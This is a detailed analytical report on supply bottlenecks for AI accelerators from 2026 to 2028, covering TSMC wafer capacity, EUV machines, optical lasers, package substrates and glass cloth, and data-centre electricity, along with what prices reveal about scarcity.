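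These checks protect TSMC from building too much capacity, but if it builds too little, its customers lose sales too. Suppose a $20,000 wafer yields enough chips for 20 accelerators that sell for $30,000 each (illustrative figures). If TSMC can't make that wafer, it loses $20,000 in sales and its customer loses $600,000. The customer would therefore want TSMC to keep far more spare capacity than TSMC would choose to. Larger prepayments or promises to pay for unused wafers would narrow this gap, as Micron's contracts do for memory.

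So TSMC invested too late to prevent a shortage in 2026 and 2027, though that choice was easier to defend in 2023 and 2024 than it is now. It has since revised its plans upward. In January it expected 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30%, and by October it expected 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). None of the additional N3 fabs had opened by then, which suggests that existing fabs could produce more than TSMC had assumed, though prices and a shift toward more expensive products may have contributed to the growth.

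Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but told analysts he was not sure whether it would dip before then. Two of the four N3 fabs will not open until 2028, so wafer supply will probably stay tight for most of that year unless demand weakens.

### Other ways to get leading-edge chips

TSMC's N2 process is the largest new source of leading-edge wafers before 2029. It accounted for 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its capacity should more than double in 2027. An analyst on the July call cited TSMC's earlier forecast of about 70% growth a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple capacity in two years. Wei replied that the figure was now higher.

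NVIDIA can't just move Rubin to N2, because a chip designed for one process needs extensive redesign for another. TSMC says that customers now begin working with it at least two to three years ahead. N2 will therefore help first by drawing phone makers away from N3, and later by being used for new accelerators. AMD's MI400 already uses N2 for its main computing dies. As more designers follow, they will again share a process with phone makers they can outbid, so logic could limit supply less for a year or two. N2 will then tighten as N3 did, as AI's share of it grows.

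Samsung and Intel both make advanced logic chips, but neither can replace much of TSMC's output soon. TSMC produces more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. If every other producer doubled its output, total supply would still grow by less than 10%. A SemiWiki commentator says TSMC's N3 process has no competition from other foundries.

A long shortage gives chip designers a reason to try TSMC's rivals, Samsung and Intel. Samsung can invest its large memory profits. It has won work on Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which Tesla is also developing with TSMC, and has entered NVIDIA's data-centre supply chain. Intel has the support of the US government.

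The delay is the bigger problem. Wei says a designer needs two to three years to prepare a product for an advanced process and another one to two years to reach high volume. On that schedule, a company that first chose Samsung or Intel in late 2026 would get large volumes between late 2029 and late 2031. Wei has an interest in making a switch sound slow, but TSMC gives similar timescales for its own new processes. Designs already under way, such as Tesla's, could arrive sooner.

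Terafab, a chip factory complex planned by Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla, is even less certain. Planned investment in its first phase, in Grimes County, Texas, exceeds $16.8 billion, according to Zhang (2026) in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*. That is about a quarter of TSMC's capital budget for 2026. SpaceX has told US regulators that it and Tesla still have to negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending commitments. A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects the project to take five to ten years, so production might begin between 2031 and 2036.

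An experienced partner could shorten that. Intel joined Terafab in April, and TSMC confirmed in October that it was discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. But Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any such fab. A week earlier, Musk had said that his companies would build and operate the complex and might sublet part of it. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* that Musk wants to modify standard tools and build custom ones wherever production is slow. People in the industry told 박 that chipmakers fear losing their know-how to a customer who could become a competitor. Even if the two sides agree, Terafab is meant to serve Musk's cars, robots and space-based data centres first.

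### EUV machines as a later limit

Samsung, Intel, Terafab and TSMC would all need EUV machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Memory makers need them too, so new factories run by different companies could compete for the same machines.

A gigawatt of Rubin systems contains about 350,000 GPUs. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, the ratio implied by the March analysis, those GPUs need about 55,000 N3 wafers. Dylan Patel estimates that the systems also need 170,000 DRAM wafers. If each N3 wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times and each DRAM wafer 5 times, a rough estimate for the gigawatt is 1.1 million EUV exposures for logic and 0.85 million for memory.

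The number of machines needed depends on how fast they run in practice. A machine that averages 70 wafers an hour over a whole year, including downtime, makes about 610,000 exposures, so producing a gigawatt of systems each year takes 3.2 machines. At 140 wafers an hour, it takes 1.6. The machines last for many years, so the same ones can produce another gigawatt the following year. ASML's output therefore limits how fast annual AI production can grow.

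In 2022 ASML aimed to be able to build 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. It sold 44 in 2024, when demand was weaker. If it delivered 90 a year and a third of them went to AI chips and their memory, annual production of AI computing power could rise by 9 to 19 gigawatts each year. AI companies could also use some of the machines that now make phone chips, though this reserve shrinks in the same way as the supply of N3 wafers.

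On these assumptions, EUV machines are unlikely to be the main limit before 2028, because chipmakers have too little cleanroom space to put them in. The risk is greater in 2029 and 2030, when TSMC and the memory makers plan to have many new buildings to equip and Samsung, Intel and Terafab may also want machines. On TSMC's July call, an analyst said ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028 and asked whether competitors might take more of the machines. Wei answered only about competition in general. In April he had said TSMC was "very happy" with its suppliers' support.

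Chipmakers can also reduce the number of exposures. TSMC's first version of N3 was expensive and had yield problems, and its replacement, N3E, needs far fewer EUV steps. In the estimate above, cutting the exposures per N3 wafer from 20 to 16 would reduce the machines needed per gigawatt by 11%. Newer high-NA EUV machines print finer patterns but cover only half as much area per exposure. They won't help TSMC before 2030, when Wei plans to adopt them, and TSMC is waiting for their cost to fall.

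## Interconnect parts and package substrates

Parts that cost a few hundred dollars or less can also delay an AI system. 张's *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍* reports that NVIDIA agreed with six suppliers in October 2026 to expand capacity for substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, and that Huang told an audience in Berlin that capacity was the bottleneck.

A shortage of substrates reduces the number of accelerators made, while a shortage of most network parts leaves customers with finished accelerators that sit idle or work in a smaller or slower cluster.

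### Network parts that could hold up a delivery

Switch chips are the network part most likely to stop a delivery. NVIDIA sells many of its GPUs in racks of 72 that work as one machine, and the Blackwell version needs 18 switch chips to connect them, so each missing switch chip holds back four GPUs. But NVIDIA designs both the GPUs and the switch chips and buys the wafers for both, so it can order them in the right ratio. A shortage of N3 wafers, which its newest switches use, would reduce the number of complete racks but would not necessarily leave GPUs without switches.

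Copper cables connect the GPUs inside a rack, and glass fibre covers longer distances. Fibre makers are expanding. Hsiao's *Furukawa Electric to invest JPY100 billion to double rollable ribbon cable capacity* (2026) reports that the company is spending about 100 billion yen ($630 million) on fibre and cable capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC Targets 2H26 COUPE on Substrate* (2026) reports that Corning is building three US plants under an agreement with NVIDIA. Several established companies make fibre, so a shortage is more likely to delay particular data centres than to limit the whole industry.

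Optical modules sit at each end of a fibre and convert electrical signals into light and back. They were in short supply in 2026. Lumentum, an American maker of modules and the lasers inside them, said in August that a shortage of components was keeping its module shipments below demand, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*.

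Customers can build a cluster with fewer optical modules, though. In a simplified network for 100,000 GPUs, each GPU has one link to a nearby switch, and an equal number of links connects those switches to one another. Every optical link needs a module at each end.

| Network design | Optical modules needed |
|---|---|
| All links optical | 400,000 |
| All optical, with half as many second-level links | 300,000 |
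| Copper to the nearby switch, optical above | 200,000 |
| Copper to the nearby switch, with half as many second-level links | 100,000 |

Both changes have drawbacks. Copper reaches only a few metres at these speeds, which restricts where the switches can go. Having fewer second-level links slows training runs that span many racks, though it matters less for answering users' questions with a model that fits in one rack. A customer short of modules will usually accept a worse network rather than refuse accelerators.

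*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that in November NVIDIA raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%. Lumentum's laser capacity was effectively sold out at the time. The forecast can't show whether every customer has enough optical modules, because NVIDIA can book a sale before the buyer's network is ready.

### Lasers

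Lasers are the scarcest part of an optical module. Silicon emits light very poorly, so manufacturers make the lasers from indium phosphide. Lumentum and its American rival Coherent hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, according to James's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (2026). In March 2026 NVIDIA invested $2 billion in each company. It also promised purchases worth billions of dollars in return for priority access to their lasers, according to Han's *Nvidia's multi-year deals with Lumentum and Coherent could accelerate silicon photonics commercialization*.

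The reported gap has grown since July, when supply was about 30% below what customers needed. On 9 October Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said the company would fall about 70% short of demand for some products until 2027, and about 30% short for others as late as 2028, according to 张 in *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年，部分产品需求缺口达70%*. Hurlston also said Lumentum had sold everything it could make until early 2029.

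These figures come from a seller and, as with HBM, may include inflated orders. But one customer backed its order for new types of optical parts with more than $5 billion in purchase commitments, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026). Those commitments equal about four times Lumentum's revenue in the September quarter and are much stronger evidence of demand than a statement from the seller.

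A supplier can be sold out and still be increasing output. Lumentum's forecast for the December quarter implies revenue about 60% higher than in the June quarter, although price rises and a shift towards higher-priced products account for some of that. Over two years the company increased capacity twelvefold at its main laser plant near Tokyo, and it plans to spend at least $350 million on that site and a neighbouring one. Hurlston says building new capacity takes three to five years. The easiest gains probably came from filling an existing plant, which Lumentum can't keep doing indefinitely.

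Designers can also get more data out of each laser. An 800-gigabit module needs eight lasers that carry 100 gigabits per second or four that carry 200. The faster type brought in just over a quarter of Lumentum's revenue from this family of lasers in the June quarter, leaving a lot of room to switch. In another design, a steady laser feeds several channels and a silicon chip does the signalling. Both approaches still need indium phosphide, but less per module.

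The shortage of pump lasers, which boost signals in long fibres, mainly holds back links between data centres rather than links between accelerators in a single building. Lumentum's pump lasers were sold out in August, and the company planned to quadruple shipments over the following quarters, according to 鲍 in *Lumentum电话会*.

Co-packaged optics, a newer technology, could make the laser shortage more serious. It moves the optical parts from the pluggable module to a position beside the switch chip, which saves power. NVIDIA had begun shipping such switches to selected partners, and Broadcom was shipping limited numbers, according to LEDinside's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches*. Lumentum expects demand for the high-power lasers these switches use to take off in the second half of 2027, with large deployments in 2028. NVIDIA and SPIL plan to raise production of optical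 engines, which convert signals between electrical and optical form, from today's low level to 15 times as much by mid-2027 and 30 times as much by the end of 2028.

With pluggable modules, a customer can install a switch now and add some of the modules later. A co-packaged switch can't ship until its optical engines are in place, so a missing optical part would delay the whole switch.

### Package substrates

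A package substrate starts with a stiff core of resin and glass cloth. The manufacturer then adds layers of insulating film and copper wiring to both sides, one after another. The usual film, ABF, comes mainly from the Japanese company Ajinomoto.

An AI chip uses roughly ten times as much of this film as a PC chip, according to Counterpoint Research. Most of the difference comes from size. A substrate 100 millimetres across has about six times the area of one 40 millimetres across, a typical size for a PC processor. AI substrates also have more layers, and Counterpoint expects them to have from 20 to more than 40. Large substrates bend more easily and are more likely to contain a defect, so a larger share is scrapped.

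Estimates of the shortage vary widely. *Global ABF substrate gap widens amid AI packaging demand* (Lin, 2026) reports industry figures of 8% of demand in 2026 and 22% by 2030. Counterpoint expected a gap of 20% because no entirely new factory would open before 2027. Samsung Electro-Mechanics had orders more than 50% above its capacity, according to a summary of Goldman Sachs equity research (2026), so it could fill at most two thirds of them. The company's figure is the least useful for judging the whole market because it may include duplicate orders.

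AI companies can still ease a substrate shortage somewhat by outbidding PC makers. But if an AI chip needs ten times as much film as a PC chip, the film from 10 million PC chips would supply only 1 million AI chips, and a production line for small substrates may not be able to make large ones. There is also less PC supply left to divert, as Counterpoint expects PCs to fall below 20% of the substrate market's value by 2030, from more than half in the 2010s.

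At least six companies make high-end substrates, and most have announced expansions. Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026) describes Samsung Electro-Mechanics' plans. Chiang's *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029* (2026) and Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026) describe Ibiden's later projects.

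| Supplier | Expansion | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, South Korea | New lines for NVIDIA | Deliveries start in 2026 |
| Unimicron, Taiwan | More capacity at Guangfu, backed by NVIDIA | Starts second quarter of 2027; full by mid-2028 |
| Kinsus, Taiwan | More than 3.5 times today's capacity for NVIDIA | Starts second half of 2027; extra capacity due third quarter of 2028 |
| Ibiden, Japan | Three times today's capacity at Ono, backed by NVIDIA | Starts first quarter of 2028 |
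| Ibiden, Japan | 151 billion yen for AI server and CPU substrates | For Intel from 2029 |
| Ibiden, Japan | A further 171.5 billion yen at Ono for GPU substrates | Starts in the fiscal year from April 2030 |

The two investments that Ibiden announced in October and November total 322.5 billion yen, about three and a half times its forecast net profit for the current year. That is a large risk in an industry that has been through several slumps. During the previous substrate shortage, in 2021, Fortune reported that past losses had made manufacturers reluctant to invest. Citigroup analysts expected at the time that demand would grow faster than supply through 2024, but demand weakened. According to DIGITIMES, Unimicron's chairman, T. J. Tseng, later predicted that shortages were unlikely to return until early 2026, which is about when they did.

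This history explains why substrate makers want customers to share the cost. Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, reports that they are also spreading new capacity among NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Broadcom so that less of it sits idle if AI demand falls.

### How a cheap part holds up an expensive chip

The glass cloth in the substrate's core has to expand very little when heated, or the substrate bends and its connections to the chips crack. The best-known cloth of this kind is T-glass, made by the Japanese company Nittobo. Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000 and contains $5 of T-glass (illustrative figures). If the price of T-glass rose tenfold, the accelerator would cost $45 more to make, or 0.15% of its selling price, which is too little to make any designer cancel an order.

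Higher prices persuade few buyers to do without these materials, even among PC makers, so they do less to end the shortage than they would in most markets. A PC chip with a tenth as much cloth would cost only $4.50 more. Similarly, a 30% rise in the price of ABF film would add only about 3 to 6% to the cost of a substrate, according to Digital Citizen's *Ajinomoto may raise ABF film prices as AI server demand tightens supply*, which implies that film accounts for roughly 10 to 20% of that cost. Film supply is expected to stay tight until the end of 2027, according to the same article.

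The designer can't easily switch to another cloth either. If a $5 piece of cloth warps a finished package, the designer loses the whole package, so new cloth must first pass long heating and reliability tests. The cloth maker earns only a few dollars on each accelerator, which gives it little reason to keep spare furnaces for a surge in demand.

By June 2026, lead times for this cloth had passed 30 weeks and supply was about 20% short, according to estimates Lin reports. *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) names Nittobo and Taiwan Glass as the two largest suppliers of high-end cloth. Nittobo may be the only supplier that customers have approved for the very best grade, according to secondhand reports cited in *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (Borecraft). *What Does Nittobo Do?* (Sean, 2026)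 explains that the slowest step in adding supply is building new furnaces for glass yarn.

Nittobo plans to raise its T-glass capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*), which is growth of about 38% a year. The latest part of the plan costs 20 billion yen ($127 million), about the price of 4,200 accelerators at $30,000 each.

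### What NVIDIA's November agreements imply

On 17 November 2026, NVIDIA announced the Kinsus expansion along with several other deals. It amended its agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics to get more supply from existing factories, and it is providing billions of dollars for new SPIL packaging lines in Taiwan, due by mid-2029. NVIDIA also said its packaging agreements with Amkor total nearly $3 billion.

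Kinsus's capacity for NVIDIA would have to double roughly every year to meet the target. How much the expansion would add to NVIDIA's supply depends on Kinsus's present share, which neither company has published. If Kinsus makes 5% of NVIDIA's substrates today, the expansion would add 12.5% to the total, and if it makes 20%, the expansion would add 50%.

The deal would make sense for NVIDIA even if a substrate shortage in late 2028 is unlikely, because a substrate costs little compared with the profit lost if one is missing. Suppose it costs NVIDIA $200 to reserve capacity for one extra substrate, and a missing substrate would cost it $15,000 in lost profit. Reserving the capacity is then worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above about 1.3%. NVIDIA may also want to gain bargaining power over its older suppliers or secure capacity before AMD does.

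The number and timing of the deals are stronger evidence. NVIDIA's October agreements with Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics were meant to raise substrate capacity to 2.5 times its current level in three years, or about 36% a year. NVIDIA expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in the first year. If its need for substrates grew at the same rate, the planned capacity would allow growth of only about 20% a year over the next two years. Revenue is an imperfect guide to substrate use, but NVIDIA's deal with a fourth supplier a month later suggests that it didn't think the first three were enough.

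Most of the new substrate capacity arrives in 2028, so growth in 2027 has to come mainly from existing factories and the first new lines. This probably explains why the Samsung Electro-Mechanics agreement changed only weeks after the two companies announced it.

None of the nine suppliers in the October and November announcements makes glass cloth or insulating film. Nittobo plans to grow 38% a year, almost the same as the growth in substrates that NVIDIA arranged in October, before it added Kinsus. Other substrate buyers are expanding too. Unless Nittobo expands faster or customers approve more cloth from its rivals, some of the new substrate lines may have to wait for glass cloth.

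### Brief or lasting shortages

| Part | Suppliers | Cost of a recent expansion | Time to add supply | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers | Two hold most capacity | At least $350 million | Three to five years for new capacity | Copper over short distances; faster lasers; fewer links |
| Package substrates | At least six | $1.07 billion | One to two years at some existing sites; more than three for the latest projects | Some capacity now used for PCs |
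| Best grade of glass cloth | Possibly one | $127 million for the latest phase | Expansion runs to fiscal 2029 | Rival cloth, after testing |

All these expansions are cheap compared with a memory factory, and NVIDIA could pay for any of them, but lack of time is a larger problem than cost.

The substrate shortage will probably last until at least mid-2028, when Unimicron and Kinsus should be close to full output and Ibiden's first expansion will be under way. The forecast of a 22% gap in 2030 looks too pessimistic because it came before NVIDIA's October and November agreements. If AI demand slows, there could be a surplus, as there was after 2021, because so many plants are opening within about a year of each other. Glass cloth could stay short for longer, since fewer companies make it and new suppliers have to pass the tests.

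The laser shortage may also continue into 2028 or 2029. Until then, it should reduce the number of accelerators much less than a substrate shortage of the same size would, because customers can redesign their networks. Redesigning them will become harder as co-packaged optics spreads. TrendForce thinks the technology could make up 35% of the optical modules in AI data centres by 2030.

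## Electricity and data centres

A missing power connection, like a missing optical module, leaves a customer with finished accelerators it cannot use. If chipmakers shipped accelerators that needed 30 gigawatts in a year, but data-centre companies opened only 25 gigawatts of powered space, about 1.75 million GPUs would be in storage at the end of the year, at the ratio NVIDIA gave for its Portsmouth site. Their owners would have paid for hardware that was going out of date. Sooner or later they would postpone their next orders, and only then would the power shortage reduce the number of accelerators made.

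Power also differs from chip parts because an owner can reuse it. A data-centre owner can switch off an old H200 and use its electricity to run a Rubin, but can't move its memory into the Rubin. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by 30 to 40% a year. At that rate, replacing three-year-old chips gets 2.2 to 2.7 times as much work from the same electricity, provided the building can cool the new ones.

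### What a new site has to wait for

The waits in the table come from the IEA, except for NVIDIA's estimate for a whole site.

| Obstacle | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Land, power and building shell together | 2–3 years |
| Permits and local opposition | Varies; stopped or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025 |

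These waits overlap, so the slowest one, usually the grid connection, sets the opening date. Before a grid operator connects a large site, it has to check that its lines and power stations can handle the extra load safely, and it may have to build new ones. A slow connection takes about as long as the five or six years that cloud companies had already spent planning their electricity supply.

Much of the capacity in the long queues for grid connections will never be built. In Texas, requests from large users rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, while the state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. About three quarters of the 2024 requests came from data centres. If that share still holds, data centres have requested over 170 gigawatts in Texas alone, nearly six times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Developers can ask for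 more power than they need or apply in several places for one project, much as memory buyers inflate their orders. Some grid operators now ask for larger deposits and give priority to projects that are ready.

Construction labour is harder to measure. Large sites need many electricians, whose apprenticeships in the United States usually last four or five years, so higher wages mostly move workers between projects. Still, construction can be very fast if power is available. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days by installing gas turbines, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

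### Ways round the grid

AI companies can afford expensive electricity. At an illustrative price of $80 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year costs about $700 million. The IEA puts the cost of building and equipping an advanced AI data centre at $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt, or $8 to $10 billion a year if spread over five years. Paying double for electricity would raise the combined annual cost by less than a tenth. Ostrovsky expects US electricity supply to keep up with demand, roughly because a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. However, paying more doesn't always get a company a turbine sooner.

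The most direct alternative to the grid is to burn gas on site. The IEA calculates that a data centre doing this needs generating capacity 30 to 70% above its demand, because turbines break down and need maintenance, and because AI's power use varies. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, the 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators for a one-gigawatt site would cost $3.3 to $4.3 billion, roughly 7 to 11% of the project's total cost. Turbines can also pollute the air nearby. Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed turbines there.

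The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That averages 3 to 5 gigawatts a year over five years. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power of all kinds but are building only 5.6, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings. The IEA says about a fifth of the US gas projects have begun clearing land or building. The two figures are compatible if many of those projects are still only clearing land. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so a developer who orders one now may get it no sooner than a grid connection.

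Power use in an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Batteries can smooth those swings, and the agency expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. They run down after a few hours, so they can't replace a power station.

Batteries could help a data centre connect sooner. Grids have to be large enough for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25% at those times, equivalent to about 22 hours a year at full power. A site could run on batteries for some of those hours without turning off its chips. If a data centre promised to cut its use of grid power at those times, a grid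 operator could offer it an earlier "non-firm" connection, which the operator may restrict when the grid is strained. Ostrovsky warns that this is technically difficult and that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy. The 76 gigawatts is also a national total, so some of it will be in places where nobody is building data centres.

Developers can also build abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Gulf states offering them energy and capital while US grid capacity, permits and politics become more restrictive. The Middle East has almost 10 gigawatts of projects planned, about ten times its existing data-centre capacity, but most are at an early stage and a war in the region has made them riskier. According to an April 2026 assessment in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in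 AI, but probably wouldn't derail the whole build-out. Building abroad doesn't always save time, since Carnegie found that US projects usually go faster than those elsewhere. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

Some companies avoid building new data centres by putting chips in existing buildings. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the chip company SambaNova is selling air-cooled racks that fit into telecoms buildings and rented data-centre space, for running models rather than training them. For very large training runs, Epoch AI has studied how a developer could link a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart into one 10-gigawatt system, so that no single place has to supply all the electricity. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they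 try this.

### Whether sites can keep up with chips to 2028

Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that HBM production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Cooling and power losses add 10 to 20% to the servers' power demand at an efficient site. For 2028, the table assumes that HBM supply grows by 40%, in line with Micron's revenue forecast, and that accelerator supply grows with it.

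Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. The table shows how many gigawatts they would add at two rates of growth. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. The IEA's satellite tracking suggests that capacity at the most advanced sites grew faster, more than tripling in 18 months, which is equivalent to slightly more than doubling each year.

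| Year | Power needed for new accelerators | New capacity at 50% growth | New capacity if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 28–30 | 15 | 30 |
| 2027 | 28–30 | 22 | 60 |
| 2028 | 39–42 | 34 | 120 |
| Total | 95–102 | 71 | 210 |

To house all the new accelerators by the end of 2028, capacity would have to grow by a little over 60% a year. That looks achievable. The 50% figure probably understates how fast companies are building, because electricity use rises only as they fill a new site with servers. But capacity is unlikely to keep doubling until 2028. Doubling that year would add 120 gigawatts, more than the average power that the IEA expects all the world's data centres, AI or not, to draw in 2030 (950 terawatt-hours a year, or about 108 gigawatts).

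The estimate of need could easily be too low. If the 26 million accelerators that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027 each needed as much power as NVIDIA's GPUs at Portsmouth, they would need about 74 gigawatts in total. Many will be Google and Amazon chips that use less, so 74 gigawatts is close to an upper limit. If the need in 2027 and 2028 were twice what the table shows, capacity would have to grow by nearly 90% a year.

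The IEA expects about 20 gigawatts of accelerator servers to be added each year by 2030, before cooling. This forecast doesn't establish whether there will be enough power for them, because it is based on projected server shipments, not a count of sites with power. Announced sites are also a poor guide to available power. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts operating in April 2026 and plans for more than 9 by 2029. The Information, whose reporter toured US construction sites, found that many multi-gigawatt projects won't reach full power for years.

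Morgan Stanley is more pessimistic and forecasts that US data centres could be 44 gigawatts short of electricity over three years, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*. If the bank counted all the data centres companies want to build, the shortfall would leave less than 44 gigawatts of chips idle, because memory and wafer shortages will prevent some of the chips for those data centres from being made.

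### Chips without power at Microsoft and Amazon

Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* argues that anyone with enough money can buy computing hardware and that energy is now the limit. The best-known evidence comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in because he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power. His problem was therefore partly slow construction.

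TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (October 2026) reports a similar problem at Amazon, based on internal emails seen by Business Insider. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of NVIDIA's GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion more each month. It was keeping some of them in warehouses because the data centres meant for them didn't have enough power, and one team complained that nobody had a clear forecast of when the racks would be installed. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice".

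These sums are large, but they buy a small part of the world's supply. Assuming a rack of 72 GPUs costs $4 million, the deliveries from August to December contain about 306,000 GPUs. Even if Amazon installed none of them this year, these GPUs would need only about 0.9 gigawatts, or 3% of the power needed for all the accelerators made in 2026. Some uninstalled stock is also normal. If installation takes two months from delivery, nearly 5 gigawatts of accelerators are waiting to be installed worldwide at any time.

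Amazon's purchasing is also evidence that chips are scarce. It used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre, but it now pays billions of dollars earlier to secure them. It would have no reason to do this if it expected plenty of racks to be for sale when its buildings were ready.

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found that customers had already taken all the capacity. Rents were rising even for NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Chiam and colleagues concluded that power had been one of the earlier constraints and that silicon was now the main one.

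NVIDIA's customers kept asking for more than it could deliver, as described earlier, and memory suppliers had sold out. This is better evidence of a hardware shortage than full clusters and rising rents. Customers rent chips that are already plugged in, so rents would also rise if plenty of chips existed but few had power. Even the IEA, an energy agency, describes memory as "a binding constraint on the rate of AI server production" in late 2025 and early 2026.

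Both accounts can be true because chips and powered buildings often belong to different companies. Suppose one company has 60 megawatts of power and chips that need 100, while another has 90 megawatts and chips that need 50. Together they have exactly enough power for all their chips, but separately they can run only 110 megawatts of them. The first company complains about electricity and the second about chips. They could trade, but large cloud companies may not want to hand scarce chips to a competitor, and a hall built for air-cooled servers can't take NVIDIA's newest liquid-cooled racks without a refit.

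The same mismatch occurs between places. Fortune (2025) described a new building in Santa Clara, California, with four floors of empty data halls. Its owner had 12 megawatts available to rent immediately and could expand to 48, with the local utility adding power through 2027. Even 48 megawatts is less than 0.2% of the world's AI capacity. According to IEEE ComSoc, the United States has too little power for its chips, while China has the power but can't get enough chips because of US export controls.

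Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) shows that they are concentrated in a few places. A power shortage in Santa Clara or northern Virginia would limit the world's supply of AI computing power only if the chips meant for those places could not be powered elsewhere. Moving to another region would not ease a shortage of chip parts. For example, a customer who can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Texas won't find more in Norway, because the same three companies supply both.

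### What a worldwide power shortage would look like

If power became the limit worldwide, most large buyers would accumulate finished accelerators for several quarters, taking the backlog well beyond the 5 gigawatts or so normally waiting to be installed. Uninstalled chips would sell at a discount while rents for running ones stayed high. Owners would also start switching off Hopper chips that still earned money, to free electricity for newer chips.

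The clearest sign of a shortage of power or buildings would be NVIDIA cutting its forecast because customers had asked for later deliveries, while SK Hynix and TSMC had unsold capacity. Weak demand for AI would also reduce orders, but it would lower the price of renting chips too. The risk of power or buildings limiting supply is greatest from 2028, when new memory factories and wafer fabs start to ease the chip shortage. A site that needs a new grid connection for that year should already be well into the queue, and a turbine ordered at the end of 2026 may not arrive until about 2031.

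## What prices, profit margins and contracts reveal about scarcity

Prices might show what limits the whole industry, whereas a warehouse full of unplugged chips shows only one buyer's problem. If one input limits accelerator output and the others are plentiful, buyers should bid up the price of that input and its makers' profits should rise most. In late 2026 memory fits this description. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports the research firm's forecast that the average price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. However, the price of HBM had been a misleading sign of scarcity a year and a half earlier.

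### What the inference assumes

In the earlier illustrative example, when only HBM was short, an extra stack was worth up to $3,000 to the chip's designer and an extra packaging slot was worth nothing. Prices can therefore help identify which component is short. If the price of a stack climbs towards $3,000 while the price of packaging stays near its cost, HBM is probably the limit.

A rising price is evidence that a component limits accelerator supply only if prices can move during the shortage and sellers charge what buyers would pay. The product must also stay the same, because a taller memory stack costs more to make, and the buyers bidding up the price must be accelerator designers. Gartner (2026) forecasts that revenue will grow by 372% for flash storage and 247% for DRAM in 2026. Flash isn't part of an accelerator, so its larger increase isn't evidence that flash limits accelerator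 output.

Prices and profit margins don't show which input is limiting supply when two inputs run out together, because more of either one alone wouldn't increase output. The suppliers and the chip designer still have a large profit to divide, but each one's share depends on bargaining. This was roughly the situation in the second half of 2026, when memory, wafers and packaging were all in short supply.

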